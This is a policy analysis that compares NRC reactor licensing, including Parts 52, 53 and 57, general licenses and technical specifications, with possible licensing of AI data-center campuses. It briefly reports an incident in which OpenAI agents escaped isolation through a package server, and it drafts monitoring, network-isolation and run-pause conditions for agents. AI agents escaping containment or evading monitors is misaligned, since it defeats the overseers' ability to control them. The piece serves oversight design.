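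Part 52 moves most of the decisions ahead of construction. Because a combined license covers both building and running the plant, the applicant needs a nearly finished design at the start. The NRC approves operation before the plant exists, so the license lists the required inspections, tests and analyses, with a pass mark for each. For example, a test might have to show that a pump delivers at least a stated flow. The owner reports each result, and inspectors check a sample of the work. Nobody may load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant has met every pass mark.

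The two newest reactors at Vogtle received combined licenses in February 2012, each with a list of several hundred required inspections, tests and analyses. The NRC cleared the first of the two to load fuel in August 2022.

The list gives the owner more certainty than a second full review would, because the agency cannot easily reopen old questions once the money is spent. The drawback is that inspectors are checking for problems that somebody anticipated years earlier. The NRC can still issue an order if it learns of a new danger, but it then has to justify acting.

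### Approvals that later applicants can reuse

Parts 50 and 52 also let companies settle some questions separately. An early site permit approves a location before the company commits to building there. A design certification approves a reactor design without tying it to a site, so later applicants can cite it without reopening most of its safety questions. A manufacturing license lets a company build reactors in a factory for installation at separately licensed sites.

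Under the July proposal, early site permits would never expire, and manufacturing licenses, which now last 5 to 15 years, would last 40, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). A manufacturer could also ask the NRC to approve operational programs along with the hardware, and plant owners could then adopt those programs. This would suit data centers well, since their security depends at least as much on how people run them as on how they are built.

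Part 53, which the NRC finalized in March 2026, offers all the same permits and licenses. Its main change is how an applicant can show that a plant is safe. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 leaves out the general design criteria in Part 50, which the NRC wrote with water-cooled reactors in mind. Applicants must instead work out how their own design could fail. They can use ordinary commercial construction for equipment that needs no special treatment, and can load fuel into a reactor at the factory. An AI agency could also set goals and leave the method to the applicant, but under Part 53 the NRC still has a numerical limit on radiation dose to rely on.

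The proposed Part 57 covers microreactors and other reactors of similar risk. Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026) describes it as a move from licensing one-off projects to licensing fleets. According to the blogger genathekernel's *NRC Part 57*, a company could get approval for a standard reactor and many future deployments, so each new project would mainly have to address its own site and license terms. The company would show that even the worst credible release stays below a dose limit. The NRC could issue a license within six months to a year of accepting an application, according to E&E News' *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*.

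Microreactors qualify as low-risk because they hold little fuel. Data centers have no close equivalent, since a small one can hold the same model weights as a large one. An agency might still define a low-risk class by what a site does. A campus that only runs models with public weights has no secret weights to lose, so the agency could reasonably give it a shorter review if its operator could show that nobody was training new models there.

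In October 2026, the NRC finalized a rule allowing another kind of reuse, which lets applicants rely on analyses and test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military had already authorized. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that supporters included the reactor company Valar Atomics, while opponents argued that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still do its own review. An AI agency would face the same question about independent oversight if it accepted tests from a developer or another government in place of its own.

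The Department of Energy's process has more stages than the NRC's. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) lists five for private test reactors: a partnership agreement, a safety design agreement, a preliminary safety analysis, a final safety analysis, and a readiness review before startup. Several companies went from an empty site to a first chain reaction in under a year. These were small test reactors, and most had not yet produced sustained power, so they are weak evidence about commercial plants. But they suggest that the number of stages matters less than how much the agency demands at each.

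### General licenses

A general license gives permission by rule to anyone who meets the stated conditions, with no individual approval. The NRC has used one since 1990 for storing used fuel in dry casks at reactor sites. The agency approves each cask design in advance. A plant owner must then evaluate in writing whether its site fits the design's limits, notify the NRC at least 90 days before first storing fuel under the license, and register each cask within 30 days of filling it.

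The July proposal would apply the idea to construction. Once the NRC had docketed an application for a whole plant, the applicant could start building part of it immediately if it met certain conditions. A plant of the same design would already have to be operating, having been built under NRC oversight. The NRC would also have to have granted the design "generic finality", meaning that later applicants could rely on it without reopening settled questions. The new site would have to fall within the limits assumed for that design. The applicant would also have to hold its other permits, have a plan to repair any environmental damage, and admit inspectors.

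Even then, the general license would not cover the reactor vessel, the main cooling system, or the systems that control the reaction and remove heat. The company would build entirely at its own risk, because the work would not affect whether the NRC later granted the license.

The proposal would also narrow the legal definition of "construction" to the parts of a plant whose safety function could suffer if workers built them badly. The applicant would decide which parts those are. It could build the other parts without NRC permission, although the agency could still impose requirements on how the owner operates them. The agency would not have to do an environmental review of that work either, because it would have no federal decision to make about it.

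Comments on the July proposal closed on August 31, 2026, and no final version had appeared by November 24. The ACRS letter about the proposal covered five topics, but not the general license. Anyone who cites the general license as a precedent for AI should say that it is an untested proposal.

### What a construction permit could check at a data center

A construction permit for the example campus could settle three things that are expensive to change later.

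Physical security depends partly on the layout of the buildings. An agency could check the distance from the fence to the halls, the number of entrances, the cages that separate tenants, and the loading docks where chips arrive and old storage drives leave.

Metering equipment is also easier to install during construction. The agency could require a sealed power meter for each hall and a place where auditors can attach their own equipment, which would help the agency notice large undeclared workloads.

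The network layout is probably the most useful of the three. Drawings show how many cables leave the site and whether the rooms for high-risk tests share equipment with rooms connected to the internet. The operator could also build in a cap on how fast data can leave.

A permit could not ensure that staff keep these barriers closed, because they can change a firewall setting or a password in minutes. The package server through which OpenAI's agents escaped served a legitimate purpose, and a reviewer looking at a network diagram would have had little reason to object to it.

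A permit could not address the models either, because those that will run in the tenth hall may not exist when construction starts, and the operator may not have signed a tenant for that hall. Part 50 allows for open questions, but the applicant has to identify them. The builders of Fermi 1 knew they had to show what would happen if fuel melted, whereas the operator of a new campus cannot list the abilities of models that nobody has trained. If the statute required the agency to find, before construction, that the facility would be safe to operate, the agency would have to either refuse every application or make a finding it could not justify. It should have to find only that the building can support the controls a later license may require.

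### Four options for the example campus

The table shows what the operator of the example campus would need under each option. These are requirements for the facility alone, on top of the developer's own license.

| Option | Before construction | Before the first hall runs in month 6 | For each of the other nine halls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gates | Construction permit | Operating license | Tests from a list fixed in the license |
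| One gate | Nothing | Operating license | Tests from a list fixed in the license |
| Standard design | Approval of the hall design, unless the agency has already approved it | Check that the hall matches the design | The same check |
| General license with notification | Notice to the agency | Notice, with the operator's written evaluation | Registration |

The best argument for requiring a construction permit as well as an operating license is that some security flaws are nearly impossible to remove from a finished building. In 1985 the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow after finding listening devices in the structure, and it eventually had to replace the top floors. An operator worried about a foreign intelligence service might want inspectors present when the concrete is poured for similar reasons. With a permit requirement, the agency would also learn about the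 campus well before any chips were running, and the public would get a hearing before the operator had spent much money.

However, the agency would be using its scarce experts to review drawings, even though theft is the only main hazard that depends much on the building. The environmental review would have to be finished before the operator laid the first foundation. The operator would also have to describe all ten halls at the start, even if it had not yet chosen the chips for some of them. The July proposal offers a way to ease these requirements. If "construction" covered only the secure rooms, meters and network connections, the operator could put up the shells of the halls without waiting.

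With a single operating license, the agency would examine a built hall with its network installed and, usually, a known tenant. The operator would build at its own risk and could choose to consult the agency earlier. The half-built halls would probably share any flaw in the first, so finding it late could mean fixing all ten.

Justice Douglas's worry about momentum applies here too. At a hypothetical price of $30,000 per accelerator, the first hall would hold $1.5 billion worth of chips by the time the agency decided. But a reactor without a license is almost worthless, while the owner of a campus barred from frontier work could rent out the chips for ordinary computing or move them elsewhere. An AI regulator might therefore find it easier than the NRC does to refuse a license.

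The gate has to come before the first hall starts, because the early halls would do a great deal of computing before the campus is finished. Between month 6 and month 15, they would together do 45 hall-months of work. At the assumed speed of 10^15 operations a second per accelerator, that is about 5.8 × 10^27 operations, enough for 58 training runs of 10^26 operations each.

The rule also has to define what counts as starting. Inspectors can watch operators load fuel into a reactor. The start of training is harder to identify from outside a compute facility, because operators also test new accelerators with heavy workloads that can look much like training. Connecting a hall to outside networks or admitting the first customer would be easier to observe.

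The license need not cover every use. The NRC is reviewing an application from Radiant, a microreactor company, to receive, store and begin preparing fuel at a site in Tennessee. Later phases, which may include fueling and testing reactors, would need separate licenses, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The campus could likewise start with permission to serve ordinary customers and run models the agency had already seen, then apply separately to host tests of models' hacking ability.

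A standard design could be approved in advance. The ten halls are identical, so one review could cover all of them and any later campus with the same design. That would save an agency with few experts a lot of work. According to National Law Review, reactor applicants who cite an approved design also get a faster track for contested hearings.

Approving a whole hall is difficult because its contents change quickly. The example campus replaces its chips every four years, and a new generation may need different cooling, power and networking. A 40-year approval would be useless well before it expired. The agency should approve only the slow-changing parts, such as the perimeter, the meters and the connections to the outside, much as the NRC's proposed general license separates the rest of the plant from the reactor. A mistake in an approved design would also appear at every campus that used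 it, so an attacker who found it once could exploit it at each of them.

The NRC's proposal would give its general license only to designs that already have an operating plant. No government has yet reviewed a compute facility for AI hazards, so the first facilities to be licensed could not use a general license of this kind.

Under a **general license with notification**, the operator would file a notice, confirm in writing that it met the published conditions, and begin. The agency would learn the location, operator and tenants of each large facility, and could build up a staff of inspectors before it had to make difficult decisions about individual projects. It could not easily delay a project just by being slow. This option is the cheapest for both sides and the easiest to introduce.

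It also depends on the operator's own judgment. A company evaluating itself against a general condition such as "adequate isolation" could misjudge in good faith, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on June 27 when they let the test continue. The dry-cask license works because its conditions are specific and the NRC has already approved the cask. Without a comparable standard for data halls, the agency would mostly learn from a notice what the operator believed.

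The best starting point for the facility operator's license is probably a general license for construction combined with one individual approval. Under the general license, the operator could build after giving notice, as long as it met published requirements for meters and network connections. It would need the individual approval before the first hall did any work for a licensed frontier developer, and the other nine halls would have to pass the tests listed in that approval. After several campuses had operated for a while, the agency could approve a standard design for the parts that had worked.

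The case for a full construction permit would be stronger if the law aimed mainly to prevent theft by foreign governments, because inspectors cannot easily check a finished wall for anything hidden inside.

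## Fitting the review to facilities built in months

If the example campus needs approval before its first hall can run a frontier developer's work, and the operator applies on the day construction starts, the agency has six months to decide. The NRC's recent reactor reviews have taken between 16 months and six years. Reviews of that length matter less for a reactor than they would for a data center, because reactors also take years to build.

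### Reactor timelines

The table separates the time the NRC took to decide from what has happened since.

| Project | Application filed | NRC decision | Time to decide | Since the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | March 2008 | Combined licenses, February 2012 | About 46 months | In service since July 2023 and April 2024 |
| NuScale small reactor | December 2016 | Design certification, January 2023 | About 73 months | No plant built |
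| Kairos Hermes, Tennessee | September 2021 | Construction permit, December 2023 | About 26 months | Excavation began in July 2024; needs an operating license |
| TerraPower Kemmerer, Wyoming | March 2024 | Construction permit, March 2026 | About 24 months | Planned opening in 2030; needs an operating license |

The review at Vogtle took 46 months of a project that lasted about fifteen years. NRC records show that in August 2009 the agency gave Southern Nuclear a limited work authorization, which let it prepare the foundations while the review continued, two and a half years before the licenses were issued. But the 46 months exclude most of the separate review of the reactor design, whose final amendments the NRC approved only in December 2011.

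Construction went far more slowly. According to a timeline from the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, the project was about 14 months behind schedule in December 2012, three months before Georgia Power announced that construction of reactor 3 had begun. At the time, the company expected to open the two reactors in 2017 and 2018. Badly made components, repeated work and the 2017 bankruptcy of the main contractor, Westinghouse, delayed the openings by about six years. Even an instant license would have saved less than half of the total time.

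How long NuScale's design certification took depends on which steps are counted. The NRC's technical review took almost 42 months, according to Freedom Bunker (2026), but the NRC certifies a design by issuing a regulation, which took more than two further years. A group of Utah utilities canceled the first planned NuScale plant in November 2023, ten months after the certification, because of its rising cost. The NRC approved a more powerful version of the design in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application.

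Hermes is a small test reactor that will make heat but no electricity. Its owner, Kairos Power, later applied to build two similar reactors next to it and received permits in about 16 months. Repeat reviews therefore seem to go faster, although the NRC was also trying to speed up its reviews in general then.

The Kemmerer permit is the NRC's best recent result for a commercial plant. TerraPower applied in March 2024, and formal review began in May, according to POWER's *A Historic First*. The staff finished their safety evaluation in December 2025, and the NRC (2026) authorized the permit on March 4. Data Center Frontier's *A Faster Path to Power* gives the process as 18 months, against 27 originally scheduled, but that count leaves out the two months before acceptance and the three months between the evaluation and the permit. TerraPower hopes to open the plant in 2030, according to Enerdata's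 *US NRC approves construction permit for 345 MW Kemmerer Unit 1 NPP* (2026), but must first get an operating license.

### Data center timelines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it built the first phase of its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. That phase had 100,000 GPUs and drew roughly 150 megawatts, about one and a half of the example campus's halls. xAI says it then doubled the number of chips in another 92 days. These are the company's own figures, and it started with an empty factory, so they leave out the time needed to put up a building.

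The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, is a better guide to building from bare ground. The data center developer Crusoe started work in June 2024. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia chips a year later, and OpenAI was running early training there within weeks. Crusoe's plan called for eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026, about two years after construction began.

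Data Center Frontier, a trade publication, reports that companies plan, finance and deploy AI infrastructure in cycles of two to three years. By that measure, the example campus, complete in 15 months, is at the fast end of what companies have done. A slower project would give the agency more time, but a licensing system also has to work for the fastest builder.

The supply of electricity and chips now largely determines how fast these facilities can be built. Data Center Frontier lists waits of several years for a grid connection, shortages of transmission lines and growing local opposition. An agency could review an application during that wait while adding almost no delay. But operators are already finding ways to avoid the wait. xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis because the local utility could not yet supply enough power. Once an operator has its own power, a licensing review could become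 the slowest step.

### Deadlines for reactor reviews

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), directs the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within one year on any application to keep an existing reactor running. The NRC must set shorter deadlines where it can. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) compares the 18 months with the 25 months that Congress set in the ADVANCE Act of 2024.

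The clock starts with the "first required step in the regulatory process" and stops only for failures by the applicant. The starting point matters, as Kemmerer's review took about 18 months by one count and 24 by another. For the example campus, a two-month completeness check would take a third of the time before the first hall opened. An AI statute should start the clock when the applicant files and give the agency a week or two to reject an incomplete application.

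A reactor is not automatically approved if the NRC misses the deadline. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order caps the total it can collect for a review. Once a review reaches the cap, the agency pays for any further work itself, which gives it a reason to finish but also a reason to stop asking questions. The NRC is also losing experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that interns and fellows would replace some of its most senior staff, according to FedScoop, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs.

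The NRC's new rule on contested hearings, published on November 3, 2026, sorts cases into three tracks. Standard proceedings cover the most complex applications, including most first-time reactor projects, and usually accompany an 18-month review (National Law Review, 2026). Focused proceedings usually accompany a 12-month review and cover most license amendments and renewals, as well as new copies of reactors that have already been built and run. Expedited proceedings cover simple matters such as small increases in a reactor's power.

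Some coverage gives 18, 12 and 6 months as limits on the hearings themselves. National Law Review reports shorter times, with Standard and Focused hearings expected to take 11 to 13.5 months and Expedited ones under six. The rule applies to proceedings that the NRC announces on or after December 3, so it is still untested.

Hearings will now overlap with the staff's review, so they will never be the step that determines how long licensing takes, according to the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask (The Vanguard USA, 2026). That overlap works for an 18-month review, but the example campus would need a decision in six months. The NRC expects to decide that quickly only in its simplest cases, and the first compute licenses would be among an AI agency's hardest. If an AI statute allowed hearings, some would probably have to be held after the first hall opened, with power to change the license.

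### Pilot reactors and their test data

Some reactors have recently started much sooner. In August 2025 the Energy Department chose 11 projects from 10 companies for a pilot program in which the department authorizes test reactors itself, without an NRC license. Executive Order 14301 had set a goal of three reactors reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. Four did, starting with Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 on June 4, followed by reactors from Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy. *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (Patel, 2026) lists Aalo's as the fourth, and Freedom Bunker reports that it started at 12:19 a.m. on July 4, about ten months after the company broke ground. An Oklo reactor in Texas followed in August.

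The Department of Energy describes the Mark-0 test as a "zero-power" demonstration and uses the same term for Valar's (Department of Energy, 2026). According to New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* (2026), engineers raise such a reactor's power only to the lowest level that sustains a chain reaction. This lets them check their physics calculations and the control equipment without producing much heat or needing to pump coolant.

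A zero-power test leaves very little radioactive material that an accident could release, which is another reason these short reviews are weak evidence about commercial plants. The companies also built on earlier work. BWXT, which made Mark-0's fuel, credits decades of government work on that type of fuel, according to Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor*. The department says commercial versions will need more tests and an NRC license. Antares has since taken Mark-0 apart to make room for a reactor it plans to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

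Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues that dismissing the program for these reasons misses its purpose. Earlier nuclear projects often went straight from a design to a full-size commercial plant, so problems appeared when they were most expensive to fix. Small reactors let companies find some of those problems earlier. This seems right, and a modified version of the idea could apply to compute facilities.

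A zero-power test is safe because there is so little to release. The equivalent for the campus would be to fill the first hall's storage with random numbers, in files the size of real model weights, and pay hackers to try to steal them. Inspectors could run this test in month 5, once the network was in place, so the agency would learn whether the barriers worked before anything valuable was behind them. Starting with a small data hall would not reduce what thieves could take, since it can hold the same weights as a large one.

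The NRC's October rule on reusing federal test data takes effect on November 25, 2026. An applicant must show how the earlier authorization meets the NRC's requirements. The applicant must also explain every change since then in the design, its hazards, the site or the safety assumptions, and show that the changed version still complies. On November 23 the agency published voluntary guidance on how to do this, according to The Vanguard USA.

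The rule's critics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Oregon and New York state energy agencies. Commenters warned that secrecy rules might keep some of the federal data from the public, and that the Energy Department and the military accept different levels of risk and have different standards for containing radioactive material. The NRC responded by adding a statement that its safety standards had not changed. This does not fully address the secrecy concern, because outsiders cannot check a comparison that relies on data they cannot see.

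A similar rule could save an AI agency months if a government laboratory had already tested a model. The list of changes would matter more than it does for a reactor, because in an afternoon a developer can give a tested model new software tools or run a thousand copies that exchange messages. The agency would need the developer to record the exact test conditions and should accept the result only for those conditions.

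### What delay would cost the example campus

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. OpenAI's Stargate plan has a similar cost per gigawatt, at $500 billion for 10 gigawatts. Prices may have changed since.

Suppose the example campus costs $50 billion, or $5 billion a hall, and the operator pays for each hall when it is ready. Each hall's computing equipment costs $3.5 billion, or $70,000 per accelerator including its share of servers and networking, and the equipment loses its value evenly over four years. Investors expect a return of 10 percent a year. A finished hall that stands idle then costs about $42 million a month in financing and $73 million in lost equipment value, or $115 million altogether.

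Now suppose that the review starts on the day construction starts, and no hall may do any work until it ends.

| Length of review | Idle time, all halls combined | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | None |
| 12 months | 21 hall-months | $2.4 billion |
| 18 months | 75 hall-months | $8.6 billion |
| 60 months | 495 hall-months | About $55 billion |

The cost rises faster than the length of the review because more finished halls are waiting as time passes. At 18 months, the limit in the executive order, the whole campus would have been complete for three months. A 60-month review, shorter than NuScale's certification, would cost more than the campus. The chips in the first hall would have been due for replacement six months before the agency decided.

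A sensible operator that knew the review would take 18 months would order the chips later, so the figures are closer to the cost of an unexpected delay than to the cost of a review with a reliable end date. An operator that delayed the project by a year would still lose a year of business, and might lose its main tenant to a campus abroad.

The table also assumes that the halls stand empty during the review. If the license covered only frontier work, the operator could rent them to ordinary customers until it was granted. If those customers paid enough to cover 80 percent of the monthly cost, an 18-month review would cost the operator about $1.7 billion. This lower cost is a strong reason to write a narrow license. The table also leaves out the developer's loss from releasing a model a year late, which could be larger than the operator's but is very hard to estimate.

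Reactor owners also pay for delay, and interest was a big part of the cost of Vogtle. But an 18-month delay is 2.5 percent of the life of a reactor that runs for 60 years, and 37.5 percent of the life of a chip used for four years.

### Ways to fit the review in

The simplest way is to review the campus while the operator builds it. The NRC did this for the foundations at Vogtle under a work authorization, and its inspectors were on the site from April 2010, almost two years before it issued the licenses. The operator of the example campus could send the drawings for its perimeter, meters and network at the start, then the security plan, then test results from the first hall.

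This fails when the design changes faster than the reviewers can read it. If the operator replaces its network equipment in month 4, part of the review has to start again, so the agency would need to set a date after which the controlled parts could not change. The agency would also face growing pressure to approve as halls are finished. If it found a serious flaw in month 6, withholding approval would cost the operator $115 million a month at first and ten times that by month 15, and officials would know this when they judged how serious the flaw was.

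Good layout can reduce the problem. TerraPower put Kemmerer's steam turbines and heat storage in a separate area from the reactor, which keeps much of the plant outside the most tightly regulated zone. The campus could similarly give frontier work its own halls and network, so that a dispute over those halls would not delay the rest.

Approving designs in advance lets regulators do the slow work before anyone is waiting for it. The NRC recently did something similar for environmental reviews. It studied 119 issues common to new reactors and reached general conclusions on 100 of them, according to National Law Review's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026). An applicant can rely on those conclusions if its project stays within set limits, such as those on noise and water use.

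Limits such as a maximum rate for data leaving the site would suit data halls better than approval of a particular design, because they would still apply if the chips changed.

But the agency would have to write the limits first, and it could easily choose the wrong ones. NuScale's certification took six years and has not yet led to a plant. Under the environmental rule, a general conclusion also stops applying if there is new and significant information, but it is largely up to the applicant to identify that information. This gap would matter more for security, because an operator that has heard about a new way to break out of an isolated network has little reason to mention it if it would then lose a fast review. The agency would have to watch for new attacks itself and tell every operator whose approval they affected.

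Approving one hall at a time suits a campus that opens in stages. The NRC did the same at Vogtle, where it cleared the two reactors to load fuel about a year apart. If the agency finds a problem early, the operator can lose at most one finished hall. But if a new hall opened every month and each check took two months, the agency would always have at least two checks under way.

The bigger weakness is that the hazard does not grow in ten equal steps. The first approval would already allow a training run of 10^26 operations, and a thief needs only one copy of the weights. Later halls could also create risks that no hall had alone. Joining five halls into one cluster lets a developer train a much larger model, and a message board shared across halls would let far more agents work together. Each later check should cover the connections between halls as well as the new hall, and the agency should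 review the whole campus again when the operator joins halls into a larger cluster.

Under approval by default, an application is approved if the agency misses its deadline, which puts the burden of delay on the agency. US drug law has a similar rule that lets a company begin a human trial 30 days after filing its plans unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. The rule works fairly well there because early trials involve few people and the FDA can stop one later. But stopping a training run later does not remove copies of the model that someone has already made.

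Default approval would also probably let the most complicated campuses, where review matters most, start without a finished review, because those reviews take longest. If an agency could finish ten reviews in six months and received fifteen applications, five campuses would start this way. Applicants could make default approval more likely by sending thousands of pages just before the deadline. An overloaded agency might protect itself by refusing any application it hadn't finished reviewing, which would be worse for operators than a late decision. Default approval would also drop the positive safety finding that reactor law requires.

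A missed deadline could instead trigger a smaller permission. If the agency had not decided by month 6, the operator could open the hall to ordinary customers and to models whose weights were already public, while frontier work waited. The agency would have to publish its reasons for the delay and refund part of its fee. Under this rule, an 18-month review would cost the campus about $1.7 billion, which is still a large sum. The rule also gives an agency that dislikes hard decisions an easy way to delay them, so the statute would need to let the operator ask a court to order a decision by a fixed date.

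## Writing the operating limits

A facility's license has to state the conditions under which the facility may keep running. A reactor's license does this through attached technical specifications, which are binding operating limits that the owner cannot change without NRC approval. The Atomic Energy Act requires them, and the rule on their contents, 10 CFR 50.36, dates from 1968.

The applicant drafts the specifications based on its safety analysis report. In an example from an NRC training manual, the analysis assumes that pressure in the cooling system never goes above 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specifications set that as the limit. The applicant also summarizes its reasons for each limit. These reasons, known as the bases, help operators and inspectors interpret the limits but are not part of the specifications.

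### What the specifications contain

The current text of the rule, in the eCFR's *Technical specifications*, lists five main kinds of requirement for a working reactor.

**Safety limits** cap the physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure, that could damage the barriers holding in radioactive material. In a typical pressurized water reactor, the cooling water is at about 2,235 pounds per square inch and the safety limit is 2,735. Automatic equipment shuts the reactor down at about 2,385, because the rule requires owners to choose settings that correct a problem before the plant reaches the safety limit. If the plant exceeds the limit, the owner must shut it down, tell the NRC and find the cause. The owner cannot restart the plant until the NRC agrees.

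**Limiting conditions for operation** are the minimum equipment and performance levels at which a reactor may run. If a reactor falls below one, its owner must shut it down or take remedial action that the specifications allow, usually by a deadline.

**Surveillance requirements** are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show the equipment still works. **Design features** are characteristics, such as construction materials and the arrangement of parts, that would significantly affect safety if changed. **Administrative controls** cover the owner's organization, procedures, records, audits and reports.

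The same rule covers plants that reprocess used fuel, and it lets their owners shut down only the part of the process that has a problem. The example campus is closer to such a plant than to a reactor, because its operator can stop work in one hall while the other nine continue.

### What earns a limiting condition

The NRC requires a limiting condition for anything that meets at least one of four criteria:

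1. It is an instrument that detects serious deterioration of the barrier around the reactor's coolant and shows it in the control room.
2. It is a physical quantity, design feature or operating restriction that the accident analysis takes as its starting point.
3. It is equipment that the analysis relies on to limit an accident.
4. Operating experience or probabilistic risk assessment has shown that it matters significantly to public safety.

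The fourth criterion covers equipment that the accident analysis leaves out. The NRC initially named four systems that met it. One of them injects a neutron-absorbing liquid that can stop the chain reaction if the control rods fail.

### A backup generator out of service

The systems that cool a reactor's fuel after shutdown normally run on electricity from the grid, with diesel generators on site as a backup. The NRC's standard specifications, which owners adapt to their own plants, require a typical Westinghouse reactor to have two working grid connections and two working generators whenever it is running. The main steps when generators fail are as follows.

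| Condition | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One generator out of service | Check the grid connections | 1 hour, then every 8 hours |
| | Find any safety equipment that has lost both this generator and its own backup, and treat it as out of service | 4 hours |
| | Test the other generator, or show that it does not have the same fault | 24 hours |
| | Repair the generator | 72 hours |
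| Both generators out of service | Repair one of them | 2 hours |
| A deadline passes | Shut down the reactor | 6 hours |
| | Cool it to 200°F or less | 36 hours |

One generator is enough to cool the fuel, so a plant with a broken generator is not in immediate danger. But the accident analysis assumes that one piece of equipment fails, so the specifications generally require all the redundant equipment to work, as the NRC explained in a letter to reactor owners. The 72-hour limit restricts how long a plant can run while one more failure could leave it without backup power.

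The generator also has to be able to do its job, which the NRC calls being "operable". The NRC's *Operability Guidance* includes support systems in this assessment, so a generator with a working engine but a broken cooling pump may not be operable. Plant staff start each generator about once a month to check that it works.

The 24-hour check is the most useful part of this entry for AI. Two generators provide little protection if both have the same bad part, and two security barriers built on the same software have the same problem.

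### How the NRC cut the specifications back

The 1968 rule was unclear about what belonged in the specifications, and over the next two decades the NRC and plant owners put in almost everything. In its notice adopting the four criteria as a rule, published in the Federal Register (1995), the agency described a several-fold rise in license amendment requests since 1969. It concluded that the volume had distracted NRC staff and plant owners from more important requirements, with an "adverse but unquantifiable" effect on safety.

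Fixing this took more than a decade. In 1982 the NRC proposed to keep only the most important limits in the license and let owners change the rest within set conditions. It shelved the plan partly because it could not define which limits were important enough to keep. Later studies by the agency and the industry suggested criteria, and the NRC published three of them in 1987. It issued shorter standard specifications for five types of reactor in 1992, added a fourth criterion in 1993, and put all four into the rule in 1995.

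Owners could then ask to move everything else into documents they controlled. They still had to follow those documents but could change many of the details without a license amendment. Conversion was voluntary.

One commenter objected that the rule would make requirements harder to enforce and leave the public fewer amendments to challenge. The commenter also suggested that if the harm from long specifications could not be measured, perhaps it did not exist. The NRC conceded limits to what it could measure but went ahead with the rule. Its argument about attention is plausible, but it offered no data on accidents or errors. The objection about public participation seems right, since fewer amendments mean fewer chances to ask for a hearing.

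An AI agency should adopt criteria like these before it writes its first license. Every incident will create pressure to add a limit, and the NRC took 13 years from its first proposal to start removing limits.

### Deadlines based on risk

The original 72 hours came mainly from engineering judgment. By 1995 NRC staff had used probabilistic risk assessment to approve longer repair deadlines and test intervals. Since 2007 the NRC has also allowed some plants to calculate their own deadlines as conditions change. The owner of such a plant must finish each repair within 30 days, or sooner if the added chance of core damage would reach about one in 100,000 before then.

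Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing one generator raises the frequency of core damage by 0.0002 a year. The plant reaches the limit after 0.00001 ÷ 0.0002 = 0.05 years, or about 18 days. Suppose a cooling pump then breaks on day 9, when the owner has used half the allowance, and the two failures together add 0.0008 a year. The other half will last just over two days. A fixed deadline for each repair would not account for this interaction.

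This depends on a risk model good enough for the NRC to accept. Nobody has one for AI training, so the first deadlines in a compute license would have to come from judgment, as the first reactor deadlines did.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal leaves the basic system in place, and the major provisions the NRC lists do not include a change to technical specifications. But the proposal would define "design basis event" and use numerical thresholds to sort accidents into those a plant must be designed for and those beyond that. The second and third criteria both refer to design-basis accidents, so if an accident moved out of that group, some limiting conditions could no longer be required.

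Part 53, the newer licensing route, also keeps limiting conditions. According to the eCFR, its specifications must limit how much radioactive material could escape in a design-basis accident.

### Four limits for the example campus

The four criteria work reasonably well for AI. A monitor that detects agents trying to get around their restrictions meets the first. A rule that agents have no live internet access meets the second if the safety argument assumes it. An automatic stop meets the third. Shared services such as the package server at OpenAI meet the fourth, because the Hugging Face break-in showed that they matter.

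The table drafts four limiting conditions in the NRC's format. The numbers are invented starting points.

| What must be true | Condition | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring (developer).** Software screens every action that agents take with tools, a log records it, and someone with authority to stop the run is on call | Screening fails but the log works | Block tool use by the affected agents | 15 minutes |
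| | | Restore screening and check the unscreened actions | 12 hours |
| | The log fails | Stop the affected agents | At once |
| **Network (operator).** Two independent barriers can each block unauthorized traffic out of the hall | One barrier fails | Check the other for the same weakness | 1 hour |
| | | Repair the failed barrier | 24 hours |
| | Both fail | Disconnect the hall | At once |
| **Weights (developer and operator).** Only listed people and machines can read the weights, and outgoing data stays below a set rate | Either control fails | Block the access or the connection | 30 minutes |
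| | | Account for every copy | 72 hours |
| **Evaluations (developer).** The developer has tested a saved version of the model within the last 10^27 training operations or 30 days, whichever is shorter | A test is overdue | Finish it, and give agents no new tools in the meantime | 3 days |
| | The model fails a test | Pause the run | 1 hour |
| **All four** | A deadline passes | Pause the run, save the model and report to the agency | 1 hour |

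Developers already use rules in this form. In August 2026 OpenAI described a system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If an alert suggests that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the teams on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well.

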